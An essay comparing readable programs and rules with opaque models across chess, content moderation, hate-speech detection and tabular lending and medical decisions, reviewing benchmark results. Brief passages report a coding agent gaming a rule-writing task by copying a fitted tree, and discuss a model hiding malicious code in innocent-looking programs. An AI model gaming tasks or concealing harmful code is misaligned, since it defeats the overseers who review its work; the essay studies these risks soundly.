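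In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) tested how well such rules work in chess. A language model wrote functions that turn a position into a number, such as the total value of the pieces or how close the pawns are to promotion. Standard software then fitted 500 decision trees to these numbers, using 200,000 positions that Stockfish had scored. The researchers measured how often each program chose the same move as full-strength Stockfish. For comparison, they used a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models.

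| Program | Training positions | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | none | 11.4% |
| Trees given only the raw board | 200,000 | 14.5% |
| Trees with functions by GPT-5 mini | 200,000 | 33.5% |
| Transformer | 50 million | 30.3% |
| Transformer, trained by earlier researchers | 500 million | 58.5% |

The language model's knowledge of chess made up for a 250-fold difference in data. However, the trees gained almost nothing from additional positions, while the transformer nearly doubled its score with ten times as many. Poesia and Sampaio list as a limitation that each function works directly from the board and can't build on other functions, as the layers of a deep network do. Using a stronger language model to write the functions does help. The same method scored only 17.2% with the older GPT-4o mini, so current models might well beat 33.5%.

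The program was also no longer easy to read. The functions in a single chess model can run to 50,000 lines, in addition to the 500 trees. A person can follow any one function but could hardly check how they all combine. This is why the Bitter Lesson still partly applies to large models. People can read a program in full only if it is short, and faster computers don't change how much a person can read. More computation can produce a better short program, but if the task needs a long one, people won't be able to inspect all of it.

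### Reading without understanding

Even a short program can fool its reader. Suppose a moderator wants to remove posts from new accounts if they have more than three links or if anyone has reported them. A large model writes:

```
if account_age_hours < 24 and link_count > 3 or report_count > 0:
    remove(post)
```

The code looks right, but Python groups "and" before "or", so it removes any post with a single report, even if the account is ten years old. A moderator who skims the code will recognise every condition from the policy and approve it. They may then watch the rule less closely than they would have watched a neural network, in which case its readability has made things worse.

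*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) raises the same concern about doctors, who may trust models designed to be explainable too much and seem less able to catch their major errors. London worries that people who can see which inputs a model relies on may mistake those inputs for causes, and then use the model to choose treatments when it was only validated for prediction.

Checking a program is harder if its author might be hiding something. One commenter on Segerie and Gédéon's proposal cites the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write harmful code that looks innocent. Malicious behaviour can pass for an honest mistake, so a reviewer has to rule out every bug to rule it out. The commenter suggests strict coding standards, such as a fixed limit on every loop and a ban on functions that call themselves, which would let software do more of the checking.

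Segerie and Gédéon would confine the model that writes the code, but their working hypothesis is that deep deception by the model can be neglected. If opaque models help audit a program too long for people to read, people have to trust those models too.

Although this doesn't make a neural network any easier to check, it does mean that reviewers should test their understanding of a program, for instance by predicting what it will do with awkward cases and then running it.

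### Where the two sides part

Rudin and London could probably agree about a particular task if they had accuracy figures for both kinds of model. London has no reason to oppose a readable model that is as accurate as an opaque one, and Rudin would find it much harder to defend a readable model that misses 50 more cancers. The choice therefore depends largely on the size of the accuracy gap for each task.

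When a large or opaque model is more accurate than a transparent one, the choice between them depends on how much accuracy would be lost and how much inspection adds. Inspection is worth some loss of accuracy if it finds faults that testing misses. There is little reason to accept that loss if good testing would have caught the same faults, or if readers overlook faults that are visible.

The law may determine whether developers can use an opaque model. They can if the regulator accepts test results, but not if it requires readable logic, however well the model performs.

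It is unclear whether open-ended tasks, such as conversation or long projects, can be compressed into a readable program. If they can't, the only alternative to using the large model is to take on a narrower task.

A transparent program or model could also decide the clear cases and pass the rest to a person or a large model. Whether this keeps the advantages of both transparent and large models depends on how many cases the transparent one can decide and whether it passes on the ones it would get wrong.

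## Classifying content and enforcing written policies

Some sentences in a content policy turn into code almost word for word. "Send brand-new accounts' short posts to the mod queue", the request that vibe-mod compiles, maps onto a rule like this:

| Words in the policy | Part of the rule |
|---|---|
| "brand-new accounts'" | account_age_hours < 24 |
| "short posts" | word_count < 40 |
| "send … to the mod queue" | action: queue |

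Software can measure post length and account age, so once the moderator sets a threshold for each, applying the rule requires no interpretation. A 39-word post from a 23-hour-old account goes to the queue, and a 40-word post from the same account doesn't. The rule is crude and will queue a newcomer's "thanks, that fixed it" along with the spam, but the moderator can foresee this by reading the rule.

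Now suppose the policy bans veiled harassment. After an argument, one user writes to another: "Lovely blue front door. Is your sister still staying with you?" None of the words is hostile. The message is friendly from a neighbour and frightening from a stranger who has worked out the address. A large model asked to compile the ban might still produce something:

```
IF replies_to_same_user_today > 5 AND report_count > 0 THEN send to queue
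```

This rule would queue any long argument that someone reported, and it would miss the message about the door if that was the sender's first message. The rule is readable, but it enforces a different policy from the one the moderator wrote.

Harassment is also hard to detect for models that read a policy directly. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a 9-billion-parameter language model that takes a written policy and a text, and outputs 1 if the text violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. On the team's own test sets, the model's F1 score was between 88% and 91% for hate speech, toxicity, sexual content and self-harm, but 73% for harassment. GPT-4o found only 17% of the harassment. The team deliberately avoided policies that require judging the writer's intentions, and a ban on veiled harassment would be hard to enforce without such judgments.

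### Spam, reviews and bank queries

Large models write much better text rules than older rule learners. In CLIPPER, a large model writes one rule at a time, concentrating on examples the earlier rules get wrong. Kumar and colleagues tested it on two spam datasets and three datasets of positive and negative reviews. With 750 training examples, CLIPPER's average error was 16.4%, compared with 26.0% for SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999 that finds its rules by statistical search. In this comparison, both could only check whether particular words appeared in a text. When CLIPPER could also match patterns in the raw text, its error fell to 14.8%.

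Results differ widely between datasets, which the average doesn't show. The table gives error rates for each dataset at 750 examples, with CLIPPER reading the raw text. It also includes HS-Tree, a decision-tree learner that uses word weights.

| Dataset | CLIPPER | SLIPPER | HS-Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 2.0% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| YouTube comment spam | 8.3% | 34.0% | 6.6% |
| Amazon reviews | 19.2% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
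| Yelp reviews | 19.6% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| IMDb reviews | 24.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |

SLIPPER did strangely badly on YouTube spam, where its error rose as it got more examples. Without that dataset, CLIPPER's lead over SLIPPER shrinks from 11.2 points to 7.7. Reviews are harder to classify than spam, and even the best rules got a quarter of the IMDb reviews wrong. Spammers tend to repeat themselves, whereas a reviewer can express disappointment without using a negative word, as in "I wanted to love this".

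These datasets have been public for years, so the large model may have seen them in training. Kumar and colleagues therefore added 1,138 abstracts of economics papers on inflation, whose labels appeared only after the model's training data ended. The task was to pick out the papers that use machine learning. CLIPPER's error was 6.9% when it worked from the raw text and SLIPPER's was 8.4%, a much smaller lead than on the public datasets. When CLIPPER could check only for single words, it did slightly worse than SLIPPER with 750 labelled examples (9.0%) but clearly better with 50 (13.6% against 17.7%). So on this task, the large model's knowledge helped most when labelled data was scarce.

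None of these numbers measures an accuracy gap with black-box models, because Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER only with other rule and tree learners. Black-box results do exist for one further dataset, which contains bank customers' queries of five types, such as questions about an exchange rate or a card that hasn't arrived. Kovács and colleagues report results for neural methods on what appear to be the same 200 test queries.

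| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Prompting a large model for each query | 2% |
| Logistic regression on a neural network's embeddings | 5% |
| CLIPPER, 200 training examples | 8.0% |
| RuleChef, 200 training examples | 39.7% |

The gap between CLIPPER and the best black box is about 6 percentage points, or 12 queries out of 200. CLIPPER's error was 8.4% with 600 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

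RuleChef's error stayed between about 35% and 40% as the number of examples grew beyond 100. Most of that error came from queries that its rules didn't match. The rules matched only about half of the queries, and Kumar and colleagues gave all the others the most common label. In Kovács and colleagues' own run, which used a different large model, the rules labelled 62.5% of the queries, and 97.6% of those labels were correct. That might be good enough for a bank that can pass the remaining queries to a person.

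The contrast between jobs that suit rules and jobs that don't is sharper in medical notes. Kumar and colleagues had CLIPPER write short programs that extract values such as a patient's age, weight or sodium level. One looks for a number followed by "-year-old". The programs reached an F1 of 93.7%, close to the 95.3% of patterns that the researchers wrote with a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1. Another rule returns "Female" whenever a note contains "woman", "female" or "girl". Anyone who reads this rule can see that it would also return "Female" for a man whose note says he lives with a woman.

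The researchers also tried to predict from a note which of 55 medical calculators a doctor would need. After training on 3,302 notes, CLIPPER chose correctly 28.5% of the time and SLIPPER 30.9%. Random guessing would score about 2%, but the rules are still too inaccurate for a hospital to use. A black-box model might also do poorly, because the notes don't include the doctor's question.

### Thousands of lines and 500 trees

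A transparent model can use far more than a dozen rules. Poesia and Sampaio built their 500-tree chess program with a method called LeaPR. As a decision tree grows, LeaPR finds the branch that makes the most errors and prompts a large model for functions that might separate the cases there. Poesia and Sampaio also tested LeaPR on small images and on distinguishing AI-written text from human-written text.

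| Task and measure | LeaPR | Neural method | Trees on raw input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI-written text (F1) | 98.8% | 99.0% | not tested |
| Handwritten digits, MNIST (accuracy) | 96.9% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Items of clothing, Fashion-MNIST (accuracy) | 88.5% | 90.9% | 88.3% |
| Choosing Stockfish's chess move (accuracy) | 33.5% | 58.5% | 14.5% |

The gap ranges from almost nothing to 25 points. In chess, it would be 30 points against a different network, which matched Stockfish 63.5% of the time after earlier researchers trained it on about 15 billion scored moves. Both networks had far more training data than LeaPR. On handwritten digits, the gap is only 1.9 points, but LeaPR made about two and a half times as many errors.

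The large model's functions added little on the two image sets, where trees that used only raw pixel values did nearly as well as LeaPR. This may be because the large model never saw the images and had to work from labels such as "digit 5". Some of its functions were still clever. One counts the loose ends of pen strokes, because a 5 has loose ends and an 8 usually has none.

Poesia and Sampaio ranked the text detector's functions using SHAP values, which estimate how much each input moves a model's predictions. One of the top three functions measures the share of quotation marks that are curly rather than straight. Human-written texts in this dataset nearly always used only one kind, while AI-written texts often mixed the two. Another top function measures how much of a text is inside parentheses. Almost every text with more than a tenth of its characters in parentheses was written by a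 person.

These functions work on this dataset, but they have little to do with how people or machines write. The quotation marks may only reflect the default settings on people's devices. Anyone could use find-and-replace to defeat the function that relies on them, and a change in an AI company's formatting might break it by accident. Testers wouldn't learn this from an F1 of 98.8% on held-out data, and few would think to vary the quotation marks.

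A second case used the Waterbirds dataset of bird photographs, in which land birds mostly appear against land and water birds against water, so a model can do well by relying on the background. LeaPR's model correctly classified every land bird on a land background, but only 84% of those on water. For one bird it misclassified, two of the three most important functions measured vegetation in the picture. The large model had also written functions about the bird's colours, but the decision trees did not use them.

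Poesia and Sampaio found these problems by ranking the functions and reading descriptions of the top few, rather than reading a whole program of up to 50,000 lines. Analysts can compute SHAP values for a neural network too, but its inputs are pixels or fragments of words, and a list of important pixels is much harder to interpret than "fraction of quotation marks that are curly". LeaPR's readable functions are therefore an advantage, though reading a few descriptions falls well short of full inspection. Testing the bird classifier on different backgrounds would have revealed its fault anyway.

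### Readable rules with a model's judgments as inputs

Hate speech depends on meaning, so several teams have kept the large model for the judgments and made only the last step readable. These are partly transparent systems. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, prompt a language model with ten yes-or-no questions about each post:

1. Does it target a protected group?
2. Is it hostile towards that group?
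3. Does it contain a slur?
4. Does it dehumanise or vilify the group?
5. Does it blame the group for society's problems?
6. Does it call for discrimination or exclusion?
7. Does it threaten or wish harm?
8. Does it encourage violence?
9. Does the author endorse the message, rather than quote or mock it?
10. Would members of the group reasonably feel attacked?

The model answers each question in a separate call, so one answer can't influence another. A small decision tree, fitted to labelled posts, then turns the ten answers into a verdict. The answers have only 1,024 possible combinations, so a person could check the tree's output for every one.

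Girón and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning, in which the same kind of language model trains directly on the labelled posts. They trained on one dataset at a time and then tested on that dataset and on four others. These are the AUCs for Gemma 3 27B, the largest model they used:

| Training data | Same dataset: checklist | Same dataset: fine-tuned | Other datasets: checklist | Other datasets: fine-tuned |
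|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.846 | 0.913 | 0.870 | 0.889 |
| HateXplain | 0.837 | 0.915 | 0.883 | 0.864 |
| Stormfront | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.846 | 0.862 |

The checklist scores 0.05 to 0.08 lower than fine-tuning on the dataset it trained on. On other datasets the two methods score within 0.02 of each other, and each is sometimes better. But fine-tuning can also do much worse on other datasets. Mistral 24B, fine-tuned on HateXplain, scored 0.924 there and averaged 0.658 elsewhere, while the checklist version averaged 0.901 elsewhere. Results on other datasets probably matter more to a platform, because its users' posts won't keep resembling its training data. But the checklist is slow. Gemma 3 27B took 2.7 seconds per post to answer the ten questions on a single graphics card.

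The readable tree explains less than it seems to. In one of Girón and colleagues' worked examples, a user writes about "you lunatics" who criticise the police. The model answered yes to the question about slurs, partly because of "lunatics". Many people would answer no, which would send the post down a different branch. The tree placed the post in a group where 57% of the training posts were hateful, so its verdict was not much better than chance.

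*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) uses adjectives in place of questions. Its system, SCBM, asks a language model whether an adjective such as "derogatory" or "prejudiced" describes a post, and records the probability that the model's answer begins with "yes". A small neural network then classifies the post from the probabilities for all the adjectives.

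Across five datasets of offensive posts, trolling and replies to hate speech, SCBM's macro-F1 (the F1 for each class, averaged over the classes) averaged 0.685, compared with 0.713 for the best fine-tuned model. SCBM scored higher on two of the datasets and trailed most at sorting replies to hate speech into seven types, where it scored 0.630 against 0.746. In each comparison, the systems were trained and tested on the same dataset, so the results don't show how well the adjectives would work on another site.

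Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues call SCBM fully transparent, but its final network has about 76,000 parameters, too many for anyone to read as a decision rule. The network could easily be replaced with ordinary logistic regression, which is readable and averaged 0.670 on the same adjective scores, only about 1.5 points lower. The adjective scores would still come from an opaque model.

It isn't clear that splitting a judgment into parts makes it more accurate. Girón and colleagues' checklist beat a single direct question in nearly every comparison. But *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, on four datasets, and asking about the parts separately significantly improved the results in 20% of comparisons and worsened them in about 37%. For three of the datasets, a post counted as hate speech if it targeted people for a relevant identity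 and was also abusive. GPT-6 Sol's results barely changed on three of the datasets, but its macro-F1 on HateXplain fell from 0.776 to 0.720.

The results may differ because the teams made different comparisons. Girón and colleagues compared a direct question, given without a checklist or labelled examples, with a tree that had learned from labelled posts. Paschalides and colleagues gave both versions the same definition and fixed the rule in advance. If this explains the difference, the checklist gained more from the extra guidance and labelled data than from splitting the question. A platform might still want the separate answers, because a moderator can check a specific one, such as "yes" to "threatens harm".

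### Models that read the policy

The main alternative to all of these methods is a model that reads the policy as written. Reddit's Rules Hub works this way, and it shifts the site's moderation from patterns towards models. The approach is clearly attractive for the blue front door example, which has no signal to compile into a program.

To make CoPE follow the policy it is given rather than a fixed notion of what is offensive, its developers trained it on the same texts under contradictory policies. A post that breaks one policy is acceptable under another, so the model can label both cases correctly only by using the policy. This required very clear policies. The team had a language model reword each draft policy, labelled the same texts under both wordings, and revised the draft until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

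That is much like writing a rule, except that the result can keep words like "dehumanise". On hate speech, CoPE reached an F1 of 91% against GPT-4o's 87%, using test data that CoPE's makers had labelled themselves. The two tied at 84% on an outside dataset. Newer large models have since overtaken CoPE. In Paschalides and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Sol beat it on all four datasets, though by less than 0.01 on one.

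When moderators edit a policy, they also need decisions to change the way they intended. Paschalides and colleagues ran models with and without each dataset's definition of hate speech, and adding the definition changed up to 28% of a model's decisions. Agreement with the human labels improved significantly in 29% of comparisons and worsened in just as many. Annotators may be partly responsible, since they don't always follow the definition either. Even so, anyone can work out beforehand exactly what changing "24 hours" to "48 hours" in a compiled rule will do, which isn't true of rewording a definition given to a model.

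Models that read a platform's policy can detect violations far better than the platform's existing moderation system. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and gave several models its policy of about 3,000 words. A quarter of the posts were a random sample, of which 2.7% broke the policy. On this sample, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation.

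| Random Bluesky posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 with the full policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Bluesky's moderation never flagged an acceptable post in this sample, but it missed most of the harmful ones. Nearly half of Gemini's flags were wrong, which would be a serious problem if flagged posts were removed automatically. Only 27 posts in the sample broke the policy, so both recall figures are rough. The comparison also doesn't show that models outperform readable rules, because Bluesky uses a commercial classifier and human moderators.

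When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed instructions and exceptions to a bare list of forbidden categories, the models flagged roughly half as many posts, which brought some models' decisions closer to those of the human annotators. But it is hard to tell how much of a long policy a model uses. The researchers had models cite the parts of the policy behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. One model, Gemma 4, cited only half of the 177 rules, though some of the remaining rules may not have applied to the posts. When Gemma 4 and another model disagreed about a post, they also tended to cite different rules, as two human moderators might.

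A model can also be consistently biased in how it reads text. Kumar and colleagues note that the AI agents in METR's hacking investigation were overly charitable. Researchers in that investigation sorted the messages with text patterns instead.

### Evading a rule that anyone can read

Spammers who read a published rule can see exactly how to evade it. Under the rule for new accounts, they can wait a day or pad the post to 40 words. Moderators can read a rule without publishing it, but secrecy delays spammers only briefly if posters can see which posts go through. If the limit could be any of 64 word counts, a spammer can find it with six test posts by halving the range each time.

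A rule stays effective for longer when the signals it uses are hard to change. Anyone can easily add extra words or use straight quotation marks. Getting an old account takes some waiting, or a small payment to buy one. A long record of posts that other users liked is hard to fake. A moderator who reads a rule can judge how easily each signal could be changed, and can drop the easy ones or combine them with harder ones.

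Hiding the decision logic in a neural network doesn't prevent evasion either. One dataset that Paschalides and colleagues used, Dynamic, consists of texts that annotators wrote over four rounds to fool hate-speech classifiers. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976 on HateCheck, a set of constructed test cases, but 0.897 on Dynamic. CoPE's score fell from 0.936 to 0.826. The datasets also differ in other ways, which may explain some of the drop. The annotators were trying to fool earlier classifiers, so people who set out to fool GPT-6 Sol itself might lower its score further.

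Word-based rules would probably do worse on such texts. The annotators sometimes changed an existing text as little as possible to reverse the right answer, for instance by negating a phrase or swapping the group it mentions. A rule that checks which words are present will often give the same answer for both versions.

Rules are easier to repair because a moderator can see which condition spammers are avoiding and compile a new version for a fraction of a cent. But a rule that spammers have learned to avoid will still score just as well on last year's held-out data, so moderators need to keep checking a sample of the posts it lets through.

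## High-stakes decisions from tabular data

Banks, hospitals and courts often have to use one row of a table to predict what will happen to a person. Each column holds a fact such as income, blood pressure or number of previous arrests. Unlike a veiled threat, these facts don't have to be interpreted before a program can use them. The outcomes also depend a lot on chance. For example, nobody can tell from a loan application who will lose their job next year. By Rudin's argument from noise, this makes a simple model more likely to do as well as a complicated one.

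Kumar and colleagues tested their rule learner, CLIPPER, on eight public tabular datasets. COMPAS records which defendants were arrested again, HELOC, which FICO released for its competition, covers home-equity loans, and a third dataset records which patients had a stroke. The other five include data on customers leaving a phone company and on whether water is safe to drink.

### How CLIPPER learns a rule set

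CLIPPER works like SLIPPER, the rule learner from 1999, except that a large model, rather than a statistical search, writes each rule. Every training case has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The rarer outcome, such as defaulting on a loan, counts as positive.

1. All cases start with equal weight. The software sets a default score that favours the commoner outcome, then reweights the cases so that both outcomes have the same total weight.
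2. It draws a sample of 100 cases, in which heavier cases are more likely to appear, and puts them in a prompt with their outcomes and column names.
3. The large model writes one rule, a set of conditions joined by "and", as a short Python function.
4. The software runs the rule on all the training cases, including those outside the sample. It adds up the weights of the positive cases that the rule matches, p, and of the negative cases that it matches, q.
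5. It keeps the rule if √p − √q is higher than it would be for a blanket rule that gives every case the same answer. Otherwise it discards the rule and adjusts the default score.
6. It lowers the weights of the cases that the rule got right, raises the weights of those it got wrong, and returns to step 2.

A rule that survives step 5 gets a weight of its own:

α = ½ log((p + ε) / (q + ε)), with ε = 1/(2n)

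Here n is the number of training cases and the logarithm is natural. Suppose there are 250 cases, so ε is 0.002, and the first rule matches positive cases with a total weight of 0.30 and negative cases with a total weight of 0.10. Then √p − √q is about 0.23. A blanket rule would score 0 because positive and negative cases have equal total weight at this point, so the software keeps the first rule. That rule's weight is ½ log(0.302/0.102), or about 0.54.

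Step 6 then multiplies the weights of the matched positive cases by 0.58 and those of the matched negative cases by 1.72, which leaves each group with a total weight of about 0.17. On the reweighted data the rule is no better than chance, so the next rule has to capture a different pattern.

The small number ε matters when a rule matches no negative cases. In one run on income data, the large model tried the condition "capital gains over $7,000", which matched positive cases with a total weight of about 0.10 and no negative ones. The rule's weight would be 1.96 with ε. Without ε, it would be infinite, and the rule would outweigh every other rule based on only a few cases.

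To make a decision, the finished program starts from the default score and adds the weight of every rule that matches. It predicts the positive outcome if the total is above zero. A rule set for predicting loan defaults might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

```
default score                                              -0.60
missed a payment this year AND used over 80% of limit      +0.54
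opened more than 3 accounts in the last 6 months           +0.31
```

An applicant who matches only the first rule scores −0.06, and the program predicts repayment. An applicant who matches both rules scores 0.25, and the program predicts default. CLIPPER keeps only rules that raise the score, so in this case the list contains every possible reason for a refusal.

### What the rules achieve

CLIPPER had an average error of 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for SLIPPER, when both worked from samples of 100 cases and had 1,200 training examples. The averages leave out one of the eight datasets, which was too small. The methods differed only in that CLIPPER's rules came from a large model and SLIPPER's from a search, so the large model writes better rules than the search.

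SLIPPER normally searches all the data, however, which lowers its error. Larger samples didn't help the large model, but it did better when its prompt included hints giving the best single condition for each column, as found by SLIPPER's search. With hints, CLIPPER's error was 21.7% at 1,200 examples, compared with 22.0% for SLIPPER using all the data. At 2,000 examples, SLIPPER's error was lower, at 21.3% compared with 21.6%. A bank with many thousands of old loans could therefore get equally good rules from SLIPPER, a 27-year-old algorithm. The large model has more to offer a clinic with only 100 patient records, and each run costs about four cents.

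The typical rule set is short, but individual runs of one version produced between 1 and 74 rules. An organisation that wants to read its rules should probably limit their number in advance.

The averages hide what happened on the datasets with the highest stakes. These are the error rates with 1,200 training examples, including those of CORELS, the algorithm behind Rudin's short list for predicting arrests:

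| Dataset | CLIPPER with hints | SLIPPER, all data | CORELS |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (arrested again) | 31.8% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| HELOC (loan repaid) | 29.6% | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Stroke | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

CLIPPER's low error rate on the stroke data is worthless as evidence that it can predict strokes. About 4.9% of the patients had a stroke, so a program that never predicts one has an error rate of 4.9%, slightly lower than CLIPPER's. The error rate gives missed strokes and false alarms equal weight, which no doctor would, so a learner that minimises it gains little by identifying the rare patients who matter most. On COMPAS, nearly a third of the predictions were wrong. Kumar and colleagues themselves warn that neither benchmark accuracy nor readable code shows that a model is suitable for decisions about individuals.

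They also measured how much the large model's background knowledge helps. They replaced the names of columns, categories and outcomes with meaningless codes such as "a01", leaving the numbers unchanged. With 250 examples, the average error over all eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. The error rose by 2.5 points on COMPAS and 0.2 on home-equity loans, but fell by 2.2 points on a dataset about who goes to college.

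Some of this knowledge may be unwelcome. Part of it may be memorized from famous datasets, which would not help a bank with its own records. A language model's training text about who gets arrested will include stereotypes as well as criminology. However, the knowledge ends up in rules that a person can check.

A readable rule set doesn't show where its rules came from, though. Kumar and colleagues also gave the whole task to general coding agents, expecting them to study the data and write rules. In 10 of its 24 runs, OpenAI's model Sol instead installed standard machine-learning software. In one of these runs, it fitted a decision tree and copied out the branches as if-then statements. After the researchers banned this, Sol's average error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%, with about two-thirds of the rise coming from the drinking-water dataset. The researchers count the trick as gaming the task.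 A bank might welcome it, since the copied tree is just as readable and probably more accurate. But an agent that ignores the intended method could also use data it shouldn't, and reading the finished rules wouldn't reveal that.

### The gap to black boxes

As in their text experiments, Kumar and colleagues did not compare CLIPPER with the best black boxes. Their eight datasets come from a study that did include black boxes, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026). Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. Black boxes are therefore not always more accurate, but a hospital could still find a large gap on its own patients.

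A wider review, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), found similar results across 143 papers and 430 datasets. Neural networks had an advantage in the early to mid-2000s, which was associated with larger networks and datasets, but generalised additive models have performed about as well in recent years. However, the papers reported their results inconsistently, and other black-box models have often outperformed ordinary neural networks on tabular data.

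Two other kinds of model are harder to beat. Boosted trees, such as XGBoost, add up the predictions of hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, are neural networks already trained on a huge number of synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a user's training rows and a new case as input and predicts the outcome without further training.

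*Talking Trees* (Yakushev, Shutova et al., 2025) compared such models with a single decision tree built by a large model. The researchers gave GPT-5 tools to view a tree, cut off a branch, graft on a new one and find the training cases that reach a given point. GPT-5 then improved its tree over up to 20 rounds, which took 3 to 10 minutes and cost at most $0.30. The researchers tested this method on 17 datasets of at most 2,500 rows. The table gives AUCs for some of the eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, and the average for all eight.

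| Dataset | Ordinary tree, tuned | GPT-5's tree | XGBoost | TabPFN v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.700 | 0.717 | 0.788 | 0.761 |
| Diabetes | 0.779 | 0.799 | 0.839 | 0.846 |
| Blood donation | 0.698 | 0.716 | 0.719 | 0.742 |
| Marketing campaign | 0.799 | 0.820 | 0.907 | 0.919 |
| Average of all eight | 0.778 | 0.793 | 0.839 | 0.844 |

GPT-5's trees beat ordinary ones on 16 of the 17 datasets, but closed only about a quarter of the average gap to TabPFN. On credit risk, GPT-5's tree trailed XGBoost by 7 points, a serious loss for a lender. When classifying pregnant women by health risk, the tree gave the right answer an average probability of 48%, compared with TabPFN's 66% (geometric means calculated from the published scores). The tree had the lowest average error of all the models at predicting medical insurance costs, but this may be luck, because the black boxes' results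 varied so much between runs.

A single tree is probably the wrong transparent model for ranking borrowers. A tree with 20 leaves can give only 20 different scores, so it can't rank borrowers within a leaf. A generalized additive model (GAM) can give each borrower a different score and is still readable. On the FICO loans, a readable additive model had a higher AUC than any of the black boxes in Rudin and colleagues' comparison. So the 7-point gap on credit risk is a reason to try a GAM before giving up on transparency.

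Building a tree with a language model also has benefits that accuracy scores don't measure. Yakushev and colleagues point out that a user can tell the model things that aren't in the data, such as a known bias in how a hospital collected its records, or a new diagnostic test that older patients never had. The user can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it relied on information it shouldn't have had, though they caution that this reasoning doesn't always reveal the model's biases.

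### Better formulas, and what they print

Coding agents can also invent new kinds of readable model that people can fit to their own data. In Agentic-imodels, Singh and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex repeatedly rewrite a program for fitting models. They scored each version on its accuracy across 65 datasets and on how well GPT-4o understood its printed text. All the datasets have numerical outcomes, such as prices, so the results may not apply to yes-or-no decisions about loans or bail.

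The researchers ranked 483 models by accuracy on every dataset and averaged each model's ranks on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). TabPFN scored 0.16, and HingeEBM, a model Claude Code invented, scored 0.19. These scores are close, although ranks don't show how far apart the predictions were. GPT-4o correctly answered 71% of the questions about HingeEBM, about four times the share it got right for TabPFN.

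However, HingeEBM's printed text simplifies the model. The text gives one slope for each input, as in a linear formula, while the program uses lines that bend. The printed slopes might therefore give the wrong reason for a loan applicant's bad score. Rudin's objection to explanations of black boxes applies here on a smaller scale. A lender could print the bent lines instead, but GPT-4o's 71% does not measure how readable those would be. Some of the other models included answers to the test questions in their printed text, and their scores dropped when GPT-4o was given new questions.

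The simplified text can still be useful. When agents used these tools to analyse a mortgage dataset, HingeEBM's slopes drew attention to a small effect of the applicant's gender, and the agents' analyses improved.

### Having a large model decide each case

A large model could also predict each outcome itself instead of writing a program. Sanatizadeh, Fatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, built a team of GPT-4o agents to do this. One agent described the columns, another suggested useful combinations of them, a third found similar past cases, and a fourth made the prediction. The researchers compared the agents with AutoML, software that fits many standard models and combines the best.

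On five well-known datasets the agents were competitive. On six that the researchers chose as too recent for GPT-4o to have seen, the agents did much worse:

| Dataset | GPT-4o agents (AUC) | Best AutoML system (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Admission to intensive care | 0.731 | 0.915 |
| Postpartum depression | 0.809 | 0.998 |
| Student depression | 0.842 | 0.912 |
| Employee satisfaction | 0.912 | 0.946 |
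| Rental prices | 0.982 | 0.998 |
| Effect of AI tools on grades | 0.500 | 0.508 |

In the intensive-care data, the agents predicted admission for every patient who was admitted, but also for 72% of those who weren't, so a hospital would learn very little from their predictions.

Sanatizadeh and colleagues conclude that memory explains much of the agents' success on the older datasets. This evidence is imperfect because, according to their references, two of the six "new" datasets date from 2023, before GPT-4o's training data ended. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current models may well do better. But AutoML is cheaper, faster and more accurate than the agents they tested, so agents would have to improve a lot before anyone had a reason to switch.

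When the researchers combined the two approaches, XGBoost was consistently the better final predictor, but the language model helped find relevant columns and combinations of them. For most tables, then, the main alternative to a transparent program is an opaque statistical model such as XGBoost. A large model is more useful for writing or improving the predictor than for replacing it.

### Reasons owed to the applicant

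In lending, being able to inspect a model has practical value because of the law. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons, or say that the applicant can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered.

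The commentary also describes a way to find the main reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, and reports the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of credit history and 20 for income, while those people average 35 and 25. The shortfalls are 25 and 5 points, so the main reason is a short credit history.

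This method assumes that every factor has its own points, as in a scorecard or a GAM. With the illustrative CLIPPER rules, the reasons are the rules that matched. XGBoost and TabPFN have no separate points for each factor, so a lender has to estimate each factor's influence, for example with SHAP values. Different estimation methods can produce different main reasons, so an applicant could spend a year fixing the wrong problem. The act doesn't prohibit black-box models, but the lender is still responsible for the accuracy of the reasons.

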